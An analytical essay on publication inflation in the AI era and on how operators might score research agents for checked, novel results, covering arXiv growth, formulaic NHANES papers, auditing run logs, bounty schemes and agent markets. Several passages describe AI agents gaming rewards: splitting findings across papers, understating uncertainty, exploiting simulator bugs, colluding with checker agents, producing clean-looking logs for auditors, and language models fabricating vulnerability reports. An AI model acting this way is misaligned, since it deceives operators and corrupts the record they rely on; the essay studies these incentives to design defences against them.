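Novy-Marx and Velikov had AI write several papers per finding to make a point, but a scientist hoping for promotion could do the same to publish more. Critics who blame operators rather than agents expect this to happen. Scientists have now used AI for long enough that researchers can look for this in the publication record. Most of the AI use in that record involves chatbots that help a person write and program. Only the most recent use involves agents that can run an analysis by themselves.

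### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. If the earlier growth rate had continued, the archive would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so roughly 15,600 papers in that one month need some other explanation.

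Writing for the archive, Boboris (2026) announced a limit on submissions in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. She wrote that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase by making parts of research faster and easier, but she did not estimate how much. She also reported that submissions per author are rising sharply across open archives in general, which more scientists joining the archive would not alone produce.

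arXiv moderators say they are seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more salami papers, which each report a slice of a larger study, along with more dense papers written by AI (Gault, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. The moderators' impressions come from handling submissions every day, but they have not published a count of salami papers.

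Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap. The rule is a weak defence against slicing, because someone who divided the weekend study into four papers could still post them all within two months. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could together post ten papers a month. The rule does give the heaviest submitters a reason to combine thin papers, since each one now counts toward their limit.

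Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits science to what volunteers have time to moderate. She argues that with AI tools, laboratory automation and agents running analyses overnight, a researcher can get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and the result is still real science. The monthly totals aren't evidence against her, because a fast discovery and a slice of a larger result each add one paper to the count.

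Conferences have grown even faster. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviews in 2024, according to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, according to figures from its organisers that Liu and colleagues cite. Reviewers had to write about 48,000 more reviews to give each paper about as many as before. But machine learning has attracted many newcomers, and they could account for most of its growth. Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in the same two years in which arXiv's total doubled.

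### The same scientists before and after

Following individual scientists avoids most of the problem with newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues did this using about two million papers posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out core AI research, where output was growing anyway. To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the human originals. They treated an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract looked machine-assisted, and compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no such signs.

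The output of scientists who adopted AI rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities. The models they used could barely do research by themselves, so most of the gain probably came from faster writing.

The method may exaggerate the gain, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. It can identify an author as an AI user only when they post a paper, so the date of "adoption" tends to fall in a productive period. Suppose a biologist finishes a five-year project, polishes the first of three papers with a chatbot and posts the other two over the next few months. Her output rises after adoption, but it would have risen without the chatbot.

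The gain varied among authors. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43% and 89%, depending on the archive, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the difference to chatbots saving more work for people who write in a second language. If so, it is good that many of the additional papers exist, because they contain research that had been held back by the difficulty of writing in English.

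Writing style became a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with longer sentences and longer words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to do so, and reviewers' scores at ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. These results don't establish that AI-assisted papers were worse on average, because they compare those papers only with one another. But a reviewer who treated complex prose as a sign of careful work would now favour the weaker AI-assisted papers.

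Saving time on writing can also reduce the time scientists spend checking. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models*, model a researcher who divides time among projects. If AI mainly helps to find promising projects, the researcher becomes more selective about what to publish. If it mainly makes existing data easier to publish, the researcher becomes less selective. Faster work is also a reason to refine each paper less, because the same time could produce more papers. For example, if a paper takes ten weeks, a week of extra checks uses the time needed for a tenth of another paper. If AI cuts the work to two weeks, that week would be enough for half a paper.

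An older form of AI was associated with a larger gain in output and a narrower choice of subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI, mostly conventional machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The gap remained among scientists with similar early careers, although ambition and funding could still explain part of it.

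Little of this looks like slicing. The AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, which would be unlikely if they were thin. Teams on AI papers were also 19% smaller, so researchers were not simply adding their names to each other's work, as scientists seem to have done in the past.

Together, however, the AI papers were less varied. Hao and colleagues placed papers in a space where similar ones lie close together, and found that a batch of AI papers spanned 4.6% less of it than a batch of other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less. The availability of data mattered much more to where scientists used AI than a subject's popularity or funding priority, which had almost nothing to do with it.

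### One health survey, hundreds of papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is one of the easiest datasets to use. Its staff interview and examine about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year round, and recent data include more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software can extract and analyse them with a few commands.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that use these data in one particular way:

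1. The author chooses one possible risk factor, such as vitamin D, and one health condition, such as depression.
2. A standard program tests whether the two are associated, usually after adjusting for age, sex, smoking and education.
3. The author writes up the significant association.
4. For the next paper, the author changes the factor or the condition and leaves the rest alone.

They found 341 such papers, published in 147 journals and covering 169 factors and 138 conditions. Pairing every factor with every condition would give 23,322 papers, and about 1,170 of them would report a significant association even if no factor were related to any condition.

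Depression alone accounts for 28 of the papers, nearly all on different factors. A single study could have tested all of these factors together and corrected for the number of tests. When Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction, only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant. The correction is strict, but it could account only for published associations. If researchers also tested other factors, found no association and didn't report them, even 13 may be too many.

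This affects readers the same way slicing does, because the tests are spread over so many papers that nobody corrects for them. It is less clear whether the researchers sliced their studies. One group sent two analyses of the same body-shape index to two journals at the same time, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and both journals accepted. But if 28 unconnected groups wrote one depression paper each, none of them divided its own study. Suchak and colleagues did not count how many papers each group produced.

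Authors also chose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of them tested the marker's link with diabetes, one in data from 2003 to 2018 and the other in data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data on both from 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years lets an author search for a period in which the association is significant, but readers can't tell from the papers whether anyone did this.

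### Duplicates without copying

The same research group then looked for duplication. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) counted papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in the same national population, with only minor differences such as the years or age range. It found 411 such papers, covering 156 pairings of factor and condition. In one year, six papers reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle.

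| Papers using the survey | 2022 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,535 | 5,182 | 2 times |
| One factor, one condition | 33 | 190 (to October 9) | 6 times |
| Redundant papers | 12 | 198 | 17 times |

Coincidence could produce the seventeenfold rise without any copying. If groups choose their pairings independently, accidental matches grow roughly with the square of the number of papers, because there are more papers and each has more others to match. Four times as many papers would give about 16 times as many matches, and papers of the one-factor type increased almost sixfold. Maupin and colleagues found that many of the duplicates reached journals at nearly the same time, when neither group could have read the other's paper. In other cases, researchers submitted a paper after the matching one had appeared, so either they had not searched for it or they did not care.

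The same thing could happen to research agents even if nobody rewards duplication. If a thousand operators each ask an agent for a publishable association in a popular dataset, many will find the same associations.

Duplicates can also outnumber better studies and draw more citations. In the NHANES data, low vitamin D is associated with depression, but the association disappears after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues identified one study that made this adjustment and three that reported the simple association. The three had 30 citations in total, while the adjusted study had two.

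It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. The number of one-factor papers rose from about four a year to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Something else must have started the growth, perhaps the free software or paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on their author lists. Language models may have accelerated it afterwards. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* describes nine open datasets where publications rose above their earlier trend and showed signs of following a template. The rise came in 2023 for NHANES, in 2024 for a database of drug side effects and in 2025 for two others. These staggered dates fit people discovering one convenient dataset after another, whereas easier writing alone should have made publications jump for all the datasets at about the same time.

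*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering studies based on this survey without additional research. Maupin and colleagues warn that such rules may have diverted the papers to other journals instead of reducing their number.

### Social scientists with coding agents

The best evidence about people who use agents rather than chatbots comes from Anthropic, which makes the most popular agent. Its *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March. While 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent such as Claude Code more than once a week. Almost all of that 20% used AI to write code for data analysis. Only a third of all AI users had drafted prose with it.

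Over the previous six months, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also submitted more grant proposals, but there was no evidence that they had submitted more papers to journals. The gain an employer saw from agents would therefore depend on whether it counted working papers or journal submissions.

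The absolute numbers make slicing a less likely explanation for why agent users posted 75% more papers while starting only about 10% more projects. The 75% gain was an extra half a working paper, so other researchers must have posted about 0.7 in six months. By the same reasoning, they started about 2.5 projects. Agent users started about 2.75 projects and posted about 1.2 papers, which is fewer than one paper for every two projects. They could have posted more without slicing, by finishing more of their projects or posting drafts earlier.

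Anthropic warns that the early adopters may have been more productive before they had agents, and that the survey measured only the number of projects and papers, not their quality. It recruited people by offering access to a paid Claude account, which probably attracted enthusiasts. The missing journal submissions may just be late, since few of these researchers had used agents for long and a working paper usually comes before a submission. An experiment now under way gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code and should show how much of the difference is due to the agent.

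Even in this optimistic group, 70% were more hopeful about AI making social scientists productive at writing publishable papers than about it improving the social sciences. One would expect this if each researcher gains from a higher paper count and everyone shares the work of reading the papers.

### Cheap writing and the reward for using it

A growing number of authors can explain much of the increase at ICLR, but not why the same people produced more in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues. Easier writing explains their higher output much better, and it also explains why people who write in a second language gained more. Counting publications can't explain the timing by itself, because universities were already doing it decades before 2022.

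But easier writing doesn't explain why scientists used the time they saved to produce more papers, when they could have run larger experiments or repeated the ones they had. In the earlier calculation, when writing took no effort, splitting a project into more papers became worthwhile only because each accepted paper earned a reward. Easier writing and rewards for quantity are therefore compatible explanations, since splitting is most attractive when a scientist has both.

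Paper mills, another possible explanation, also depend on publication counts. Their customers buy authorship because an employer or promotion committee wants publications, so the mills would lose much of their market if publications weren't counted. Suchak and colleagues suspect that mills use the NHANES template, but they do not attribute any particular paper to a mill.

To find out how much the counts contribute, researchers would have to compare scientists who have the same AI tools but face stronger or weaker rewards for quantity. None of these studies does so, and the nearest comparisons are hard to interpret. Between 2014 and 2020, two of the 25 one-factor papers that Suchak and colleagues found had a main author based in China. From 2021 to 2024, 292 of 316 did. They mention the incentives that Chinese researchers face as one possible reason, and small groups mass-producing papers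 as another. AI writing tools also save more work for authors who don't write in English, so the shift is consistent with all three explanations.

Kusumegi and colleagues offer a slightly better comparison, between authors with Asian names who work in Asia and those who work in English-speaking countries. If Asian employers reward quantity more, and this drives the extra papers, the first group should gain more from AI. Its gain was significantly larger only on bioRxiv. This is weak evidence against employers' incentives being the main cause, but names are a poor guide to a person's first language, and scientists in Britain and North America also report strong pressure to publish.

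*The Rise of Large Language Models (2026)* reports that grants from the US National Institutes of Health with more signs of AI use led to more publications, mostly outside the highly cited group. Grants from the US National Science Foundation showed no detectable relationship between AI use and publications. The setting evidently matters, but the agencies fund different sciences, and nobody has shown that either rewards quantity more than the other. The figures cover only the first year or two after each award.

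The evidence is therefore strong that operators have the opportunity to distort the literature, but weaker that publication counts motivate them to do so. Scientists who use AI are publishing more, and in at least one field the literature is filling with thin, repetitive papers that didn't require agents trained or selected to produce them. Operators are the best-documented route from publication counts to a distorted literature, but we can't tell whether they are the main one, because nobody has measured how much agents split findings across papers when their operators don't ask for it.

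Anthropic's experiment could come close to testing whether researchers use AI to raise their paper counts. In its survey, doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents more than twice as often as tenured professors, and Anthropic suggests career pressure as one of several reasons. If random access to an agent raised output by 40% among researchers who still needed a permanent job and by 10% among those who had one, the difference would suggest that paper counts were a motive. But younger researchers might also be better at using agents, so the experimenters would need to compare junior researchers in departments that count papers with those in departments that don't. They would then have to read the extra papers to see whether researchers had split one study into several papers.

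## Can agents be paid for checked and distinct results?

Operators don't have to wait for that experiment, because they decide what earns an agent a point. A university that counts papers can see little of how its scientists produced them. An operator has the run log, and can rerun the code, hold back data until the agent has filed a plan, and send a second agent to look for earlier work. The operator can also change a scoring rule the same day a loophole is found, whereas Norway used its weighted indicator to fund universities for nearly twenty years. On this optimistic view, the distortions come from poor scoring rules, and agents that earned points only for checked results that added to existing knowledge would gain nothing by slicing, duplicating or inflating their results.

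How far this works depends on how much the checking costs and who has to do it.

### Auditing the run log

After finding flaws in two research agents, Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could detect them. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor, a 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each project as having the flaw or not. It received either the project's paper alone or the paper with its run log and code.

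| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with log and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would score 50%. With the log and code, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones.

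Even this imperfect auditor could weaken the incentive to cut corners if an operator rewarded only the papers that pass its audit. When the auditor reads only the paper, it passes 53% of flawed papers and 56% of sound ones, so a flawed paper earns on average about 95% as much as a sound one. When it also reads the log and code, it passes 22% of flawed papers and 70% of sound ones, so a flawed paper earns only 31% as much. An agent would then gain from cutting corners only if doing so let it write papers more than three times as fast.

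The auditor may be less useful in practice than its results on this test set suggest. Agents rarely leaked data or misused metrics on their own, so Luo and colleagues inserted some of these flaws by hand, for example by adding the test data to the training set and editing the log to match. Such edits may be easier to find than natural mistakes. The auditor's instructions also specified which flaw to look for.

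Half of the projects were flawed, which is probably a higher share than an operator would see. If only 100 papers in 1,000 had a flaw, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 sound ones, so most of the papers it flagged would be sound. It would be more useful for choosing which papers people should check, since they would have to read 348 instead of 1,000, though they would miss 22 flawed ones.

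Newer models would probably make better auditors. But Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss flaws that don't appear in a log, and training an agent against an auditor would reward logs that look clean. Automated reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers in tests, so their approval can't replace an audit.

### Plans filed before the results

An agent has less room to inflate a result if it must commit to an analysis in advance. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a test that imposes this requirement on agents as they try to replicate findings from 39 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The agent reads the original paper and files a plan covering the hypothesis, data and analysis. It then runs the analysis on new data, compares what it did with its plan, and decides whether the finding held up. Human teams had already tried to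 replicate the same studies, and 20 of the 39 findings had held up.

The best of the four models, GPT-5, agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 studies. GPT-5-mini agreed on 19, one fewer than if it had always answered yes. These models are now old. The benchmark was also not designed to measure whether plans reduce inflation. Every agent had to file a plan, so there is no comparison group without plans.

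One of its results is that GPT-5 spent longer exploring the data before filing a plan, and wrote more detailed plans, when it had to write its own code instead of adapting existing code. But a plan can fail if the agent has already explored the data, because the agent could pick the analysis that works and file that as its plan. The operator can prevent this by releasing the data only after the plan is filed, which a university can rarely do with its scientists. A separate program should then apply the plan's decision rule, since agents don't always follow their own rules.

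Plans also don't settle which analysis is right. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces another benchmark, which will test whether agents choose consistently and transparently when several analyses of the same data are equally justifiable.

An operator could go further and reward a good plan whatever the result, as journals do when they accept registered reports. Null results would then be rewarded as much as positive ones. But an agent could still submit four plans for the weekend study instead of one, so rewarding plans would not prevent slicing.

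### Paying for what a result adds

One agent might measure how much a new training method improves accuracy in chemistry and report this single finding in three papers with different titles. Another might complete the weekend study and split it into four papers, one per subject.

A plain count pays one point per paper. A quality-weighted count pays according to a reviewer's rating of each paper on its own. Say that a paper about one subject is worth 2 points and the complete weekend study is worth 6. A third rule pays for the information that a paper adds. One way to do this is to express the payer's uncertainty about an effect as a standard deviation, and to pay one point each time a paper halves it:

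payment = log₂(uncertainty before / uncertainty after).

Suppose the payer starts with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points about each effect, and a good experiment reduces this to 0.5. The uncertainty has halved twice, so the result earns 2 points.

| Rule | Finding reported once | Finding reported three times | Study in one paper | Study in four papers | What the payer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
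| Plain count | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | How many papers arrived |
| Quality-weighted count | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | How good each paper is by itself |
| Added information | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | What was already known, which data each paper uses and how precise it really is |

Repeating and slicing raise the two agents' combined reward from 2 to 7 points under the plain count and from 8 to 14 under the quality-weighted count. Under the third rule, it stays at 10. The second and third reports of the chemistry finding earn nothing because they leave the uncertainty at 0.5, and log₂(0.5/0.5) is zero. Splitting up the evidence for a single effect earns nothing extra either, because reducing the uncertainty from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0.5 earns the same 2 points as doing it in one step. The total depends only on the starting and final uncertainty, as with the potential-based rewards that left the looping agent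 with no gain.

The rule also gives sensible credit for null results. Each of the three null results in the weekend study earns as much as the gain in medicine if it is equally precise. A weak experiment that reduces the uncertainty only from 2 to 1.8 earns 0.15 points.

The difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the payer may mistake the three chemistry reports for three separate experiments. If so, the calculated uncertainty falls to 0.36 and then to 0.29, and the agent earns 2.76 points. That is much less than the triple payment under a plain count, but the agent still gains from the extra reports if they take no effort to write. A real replication with new data would earn the same 0.48 points as the first disguised copy, although it might reveal a mistake in the original experiment. An operator who wants replications would have to pay extra for them, which would also make disguised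 copies more profitable.

The rule also gives agents a reason to understate their uncertainty. An agent that claims an uncertainty of 0.25 when the true figure is 0.5 earns 3 points instead of 2, so the payments are only as reliable as the audit of those claims. The payer also needs to search the literature reliably, which the models in Gupta and Pruthi's test could not do. Finally, the formula gives as many points for an effect in crossword puzzles as for one in medicine, so an agent could test a thousand trivial subjects and earn 2 points for each, unless somebody decides which questions matter.

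### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical results are the cheapest to check. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an operator can be sure the proof is correct without paying anyone to read it. An agent then has almost no way to inflate its count by claiming theorems it hasn't proved.

Correct theorems can still be worthless. An agent that earns a point for each theorem verified in Lean could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on indefinitely. These theorems are checked and distinct, but nobody needs them. The agent could also earn more points by splitting up a long proof, which usually consists of many smaller results that Lean can verify separately. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, and many of the AI solutions to Erdős problems were already known.

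The operator can avoid much of this by choosing the theorems. The operator writes a list of open problems in Lean and pays once for each, so splitting a result or proving it again earns nothing. Mathematicians have to check that each formal statement means what they intended, because otherwise an agent can collect the reward by solving a trivial version. They also have to search for earlier solutions. Even then, the agent earns nothing for a theorem that nobody thought to list.

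### Security flaws that people have to check

In security research, people do much of the checking. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists some of them in a public ledger. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown.

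| What to count, as of November 2, 2026 | Total |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models had proposed | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries without duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Flaws marked fixed | 217 |

The first total is 175 times the last. An operator who paid per proposed flaw would pay mostly for findings that nobody outside the company had examined. Paying per fix would tie payment to a count that is much harder to inflate.

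Fixes are a poor measure in other ways, though. VulnCheck counts only 15 new fixes between September and November, when total findings grew by 11,813, and treats this as a sign of failure. Anthropic agrees that patches are a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed flaws, but points out that they take a long time to create. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. If an agent earned a point per fix, its score would also depend on how quickly other people did their part of the work.

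Checking for correctness is not enough, because a correct finding can still add nothing. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's vulnerability candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

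Slow checking can produce duplicates. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. If agents were paid for added information, a flaw would lose its value while it waited in the queue, even if the agent had never repeated itself.

The queue is long because people can't review the findings fast enough. By October 8, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That is about a fifth, far below the 75% of submissions that outsiders had to audit in the model of authors and reviewers. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings to projects that sign up, and the projects check them.

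One of these projects was curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. On November 5 it received a message claiming 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Nearly all the reports identified a real problem, but anyone paying per claimed vulnerability would have paid for nine claims for each confirmed one. Some of the gap between claimed and confirmed vulnerabilities depends on the payer's definition, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

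### A bounty for confirmed flaws

The curl project also paid for checked results. Its bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting security flaws, began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes that more than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and many of the rest were made up by language models. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

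The rule was sound in one sense, because false reports had never earned anything, but senders lost almost nothing by submitting them. With an average reward of about $1,150, a report with a 5% chance of success is worth about $57 to its sender, and a language model can write one in minutes. The burden fell on the maintainers, who had to check the reports. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, estimates that assessing a report takes hours or days and usually involves several people. If each report takes eight person-hours, finding one real vulnerability requires 53 hours of checking when 15% of reports are real and 160 hours when 5% are.

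According to LWN, the maintainers first tried other remedies. They asked reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Stenberg decided against an entry fee because international payments are complicated and a fee would discourage some people with real findings.

In principle, a refundable deposit would have worked. With a reward of $1,150 and a $61 deposit that reporters lose when a report is wrong, someone with a 5% chance of success would lose slightly on average, while someone with a 15% chance would still gain about $120 per report. An operator can give an agent the same incentive by subtracting points for each rejected result, without bank transfers or the risk that the agent will come back under another name. Curl's experience is therefore a stronger warning for journals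 and other institutions that accept work from strangers than for operators who score their own agents.

After curl removed the reward, reports slowed at first, but by April it was getting about twice as many as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The reports had improved, and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

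Anthropic attributes the improvement in reports to better models, whose success rate on one test of finding vulnerabilities rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% this year, so it would be a mistake to credit the end of the bounty. Money can't be the whole explanation for the earlier flood either, since other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports over the same period. Reporters may also want public credit for vulnerabilities, and those credits can be counted too.

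People still exaggerate problems when they aren't paid to report them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says it is almost unheard of for anyone to understate a problem's severity. His slides for a talk on *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) link duplicates to several people running the same tools. Curl now handles less serious reports in public so that more people can help. Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), also announces a limit of two open code contributions per person, similar to arXiv's cap on papers. This limit protects the maintainers' time but applies to good and bad contributions alike.

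### Markets for results

If the problem is that authors don't pay for checking, a market could charge them for it. In a September 2026 proposal for agentic economies, Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing hypotheses to approach zero while the cost of testing them stays high. They want agents to compare a hypothesis's potential value with the cost of testing it, and to trade for scarce resources such as laboratory time.

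A simple version would deduct points from an agent for each check of its results. Suppose a confirmed result earns 2 points and each check deducts 0.5. An agent that gives its result a 5% chance of surviving would expect to earn 0.1 points, less than the deduction, and would not request the check. At 50% it would expect to earn 1 point and would request it. The agent then has a reason to filter its own results, which curl's bounty never gave to reporters.

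Tomašev and colleagues describe autonomous agents as particularly good at finding ways to earn a reward without meeting the objective behind it. They make this point about simulations, which are much cheaper than laboratory experiments but only approximate the real world. An agent rewarded for finding stable battery materials in a simulator might find ones that are stable only because of a bug in the simulator. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulations to decide which experiments to run, but would not accept simulated results as equal to experimental ones.

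They also warn about collusion, which they define as a group of agents secretly cooperating for their own gain at the expense of other agents or the rules. Suppose an approved paper earns its author 2 points and its checker 0.1. The author can offer the checker another 0.5 to approve a bad paper, and both gain points. Assigning checkers at random makes this harder. If one checker in ten is corrupt, a bad paper has a 10% chance of reaching a corrupt checker and about a 1% chance of reaching two in a row.

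Random assignment helps less when honest checkers make the same mistakes. Copies of one model could approve the same bad paper without coordinating, which would look much like collusion to the operator. Using different models helps, but different models also share many errors.

A market can reward important results when buyers need them, as when a company wants to know whether a particular battery will last. It works less well for basic findings, which anyone can use once they are public. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that markets can fail to produce such knowledge without deliberate design, that a result's impact is not always predictable, and that not every outcome has an economic value. Somebody would still have to fund the questions that no buyer wants to pay for. Their paper outlines an infrastructure that has yet to be built, so it is best read as a list of problems that a market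 would have to solve, and it can't show that agents would trade honestly.

### What the remedies cost

Audits need complete logs, and these can be too long for an auditor to read. In ReplicatorBench, when a log was too long for the model, the system kept the first 2,000 lines and asked the agent to rerun its analysis with a compact summary. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an auditor who relies on such a summary is partly trusting the agent's own account. Outsiders may get no log at all if a company considers its methods confidential. Because of false alarms, an operator who refused to pay for anything the auditor flagged would also reject 30% of sound work.

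Fixed plans can suppress exploration. Suppose the agent notices during the weekend study that the gain in medicine comes entirely from questions about drug doses. This could be the study's most interesting result, or it could be luck. If only planned analyses earn points, the agent has no reason to follow it up. The operator could let the agent file a second plan and test the idea on questions it has not yet seen. But reserving half the questions for this makes the standard error of the original comparison about 41% larger. ReplicatorBench can't show how much exploration is lost in practice, because its agents were repeating other people's studies and had little reason to explore.

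Penalties for rejected results discourage people from submitting results that are unlikely to be accepted. With curl's average reward and a $61 deposit, someone who thought a flaw had a 4% chance of being a serious vulnerability would lose money on average by reporting it, even though the maintainers might want to know about it. An operator can raise the reward for serious flaws, but that gives every reporter a stronger reason to call a flaw serious.

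Paying for added information encourages agents to rush. The first agent to measure an effect earns 2 points and the second earns 0.48, so an agent that spends an extra day checking its result could lose about three quarters of its pay to a faster rival. Human scientists already race to be first. An operator could pay both agents equally if their results arrived within the same month, but it would then be knowingly paying for some duplication.

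All of these schemes also draw agents towards work that is easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues already expect fields where computers can verify results to advance faster than others. If only checked results earn points, an agent that can prove a theorem in an afternoon has little reason to start a clinical study whose results take years to confirm. The operator could set aside part of the reward for slow or uncertain work, but would have to decide how to award it without counting results.
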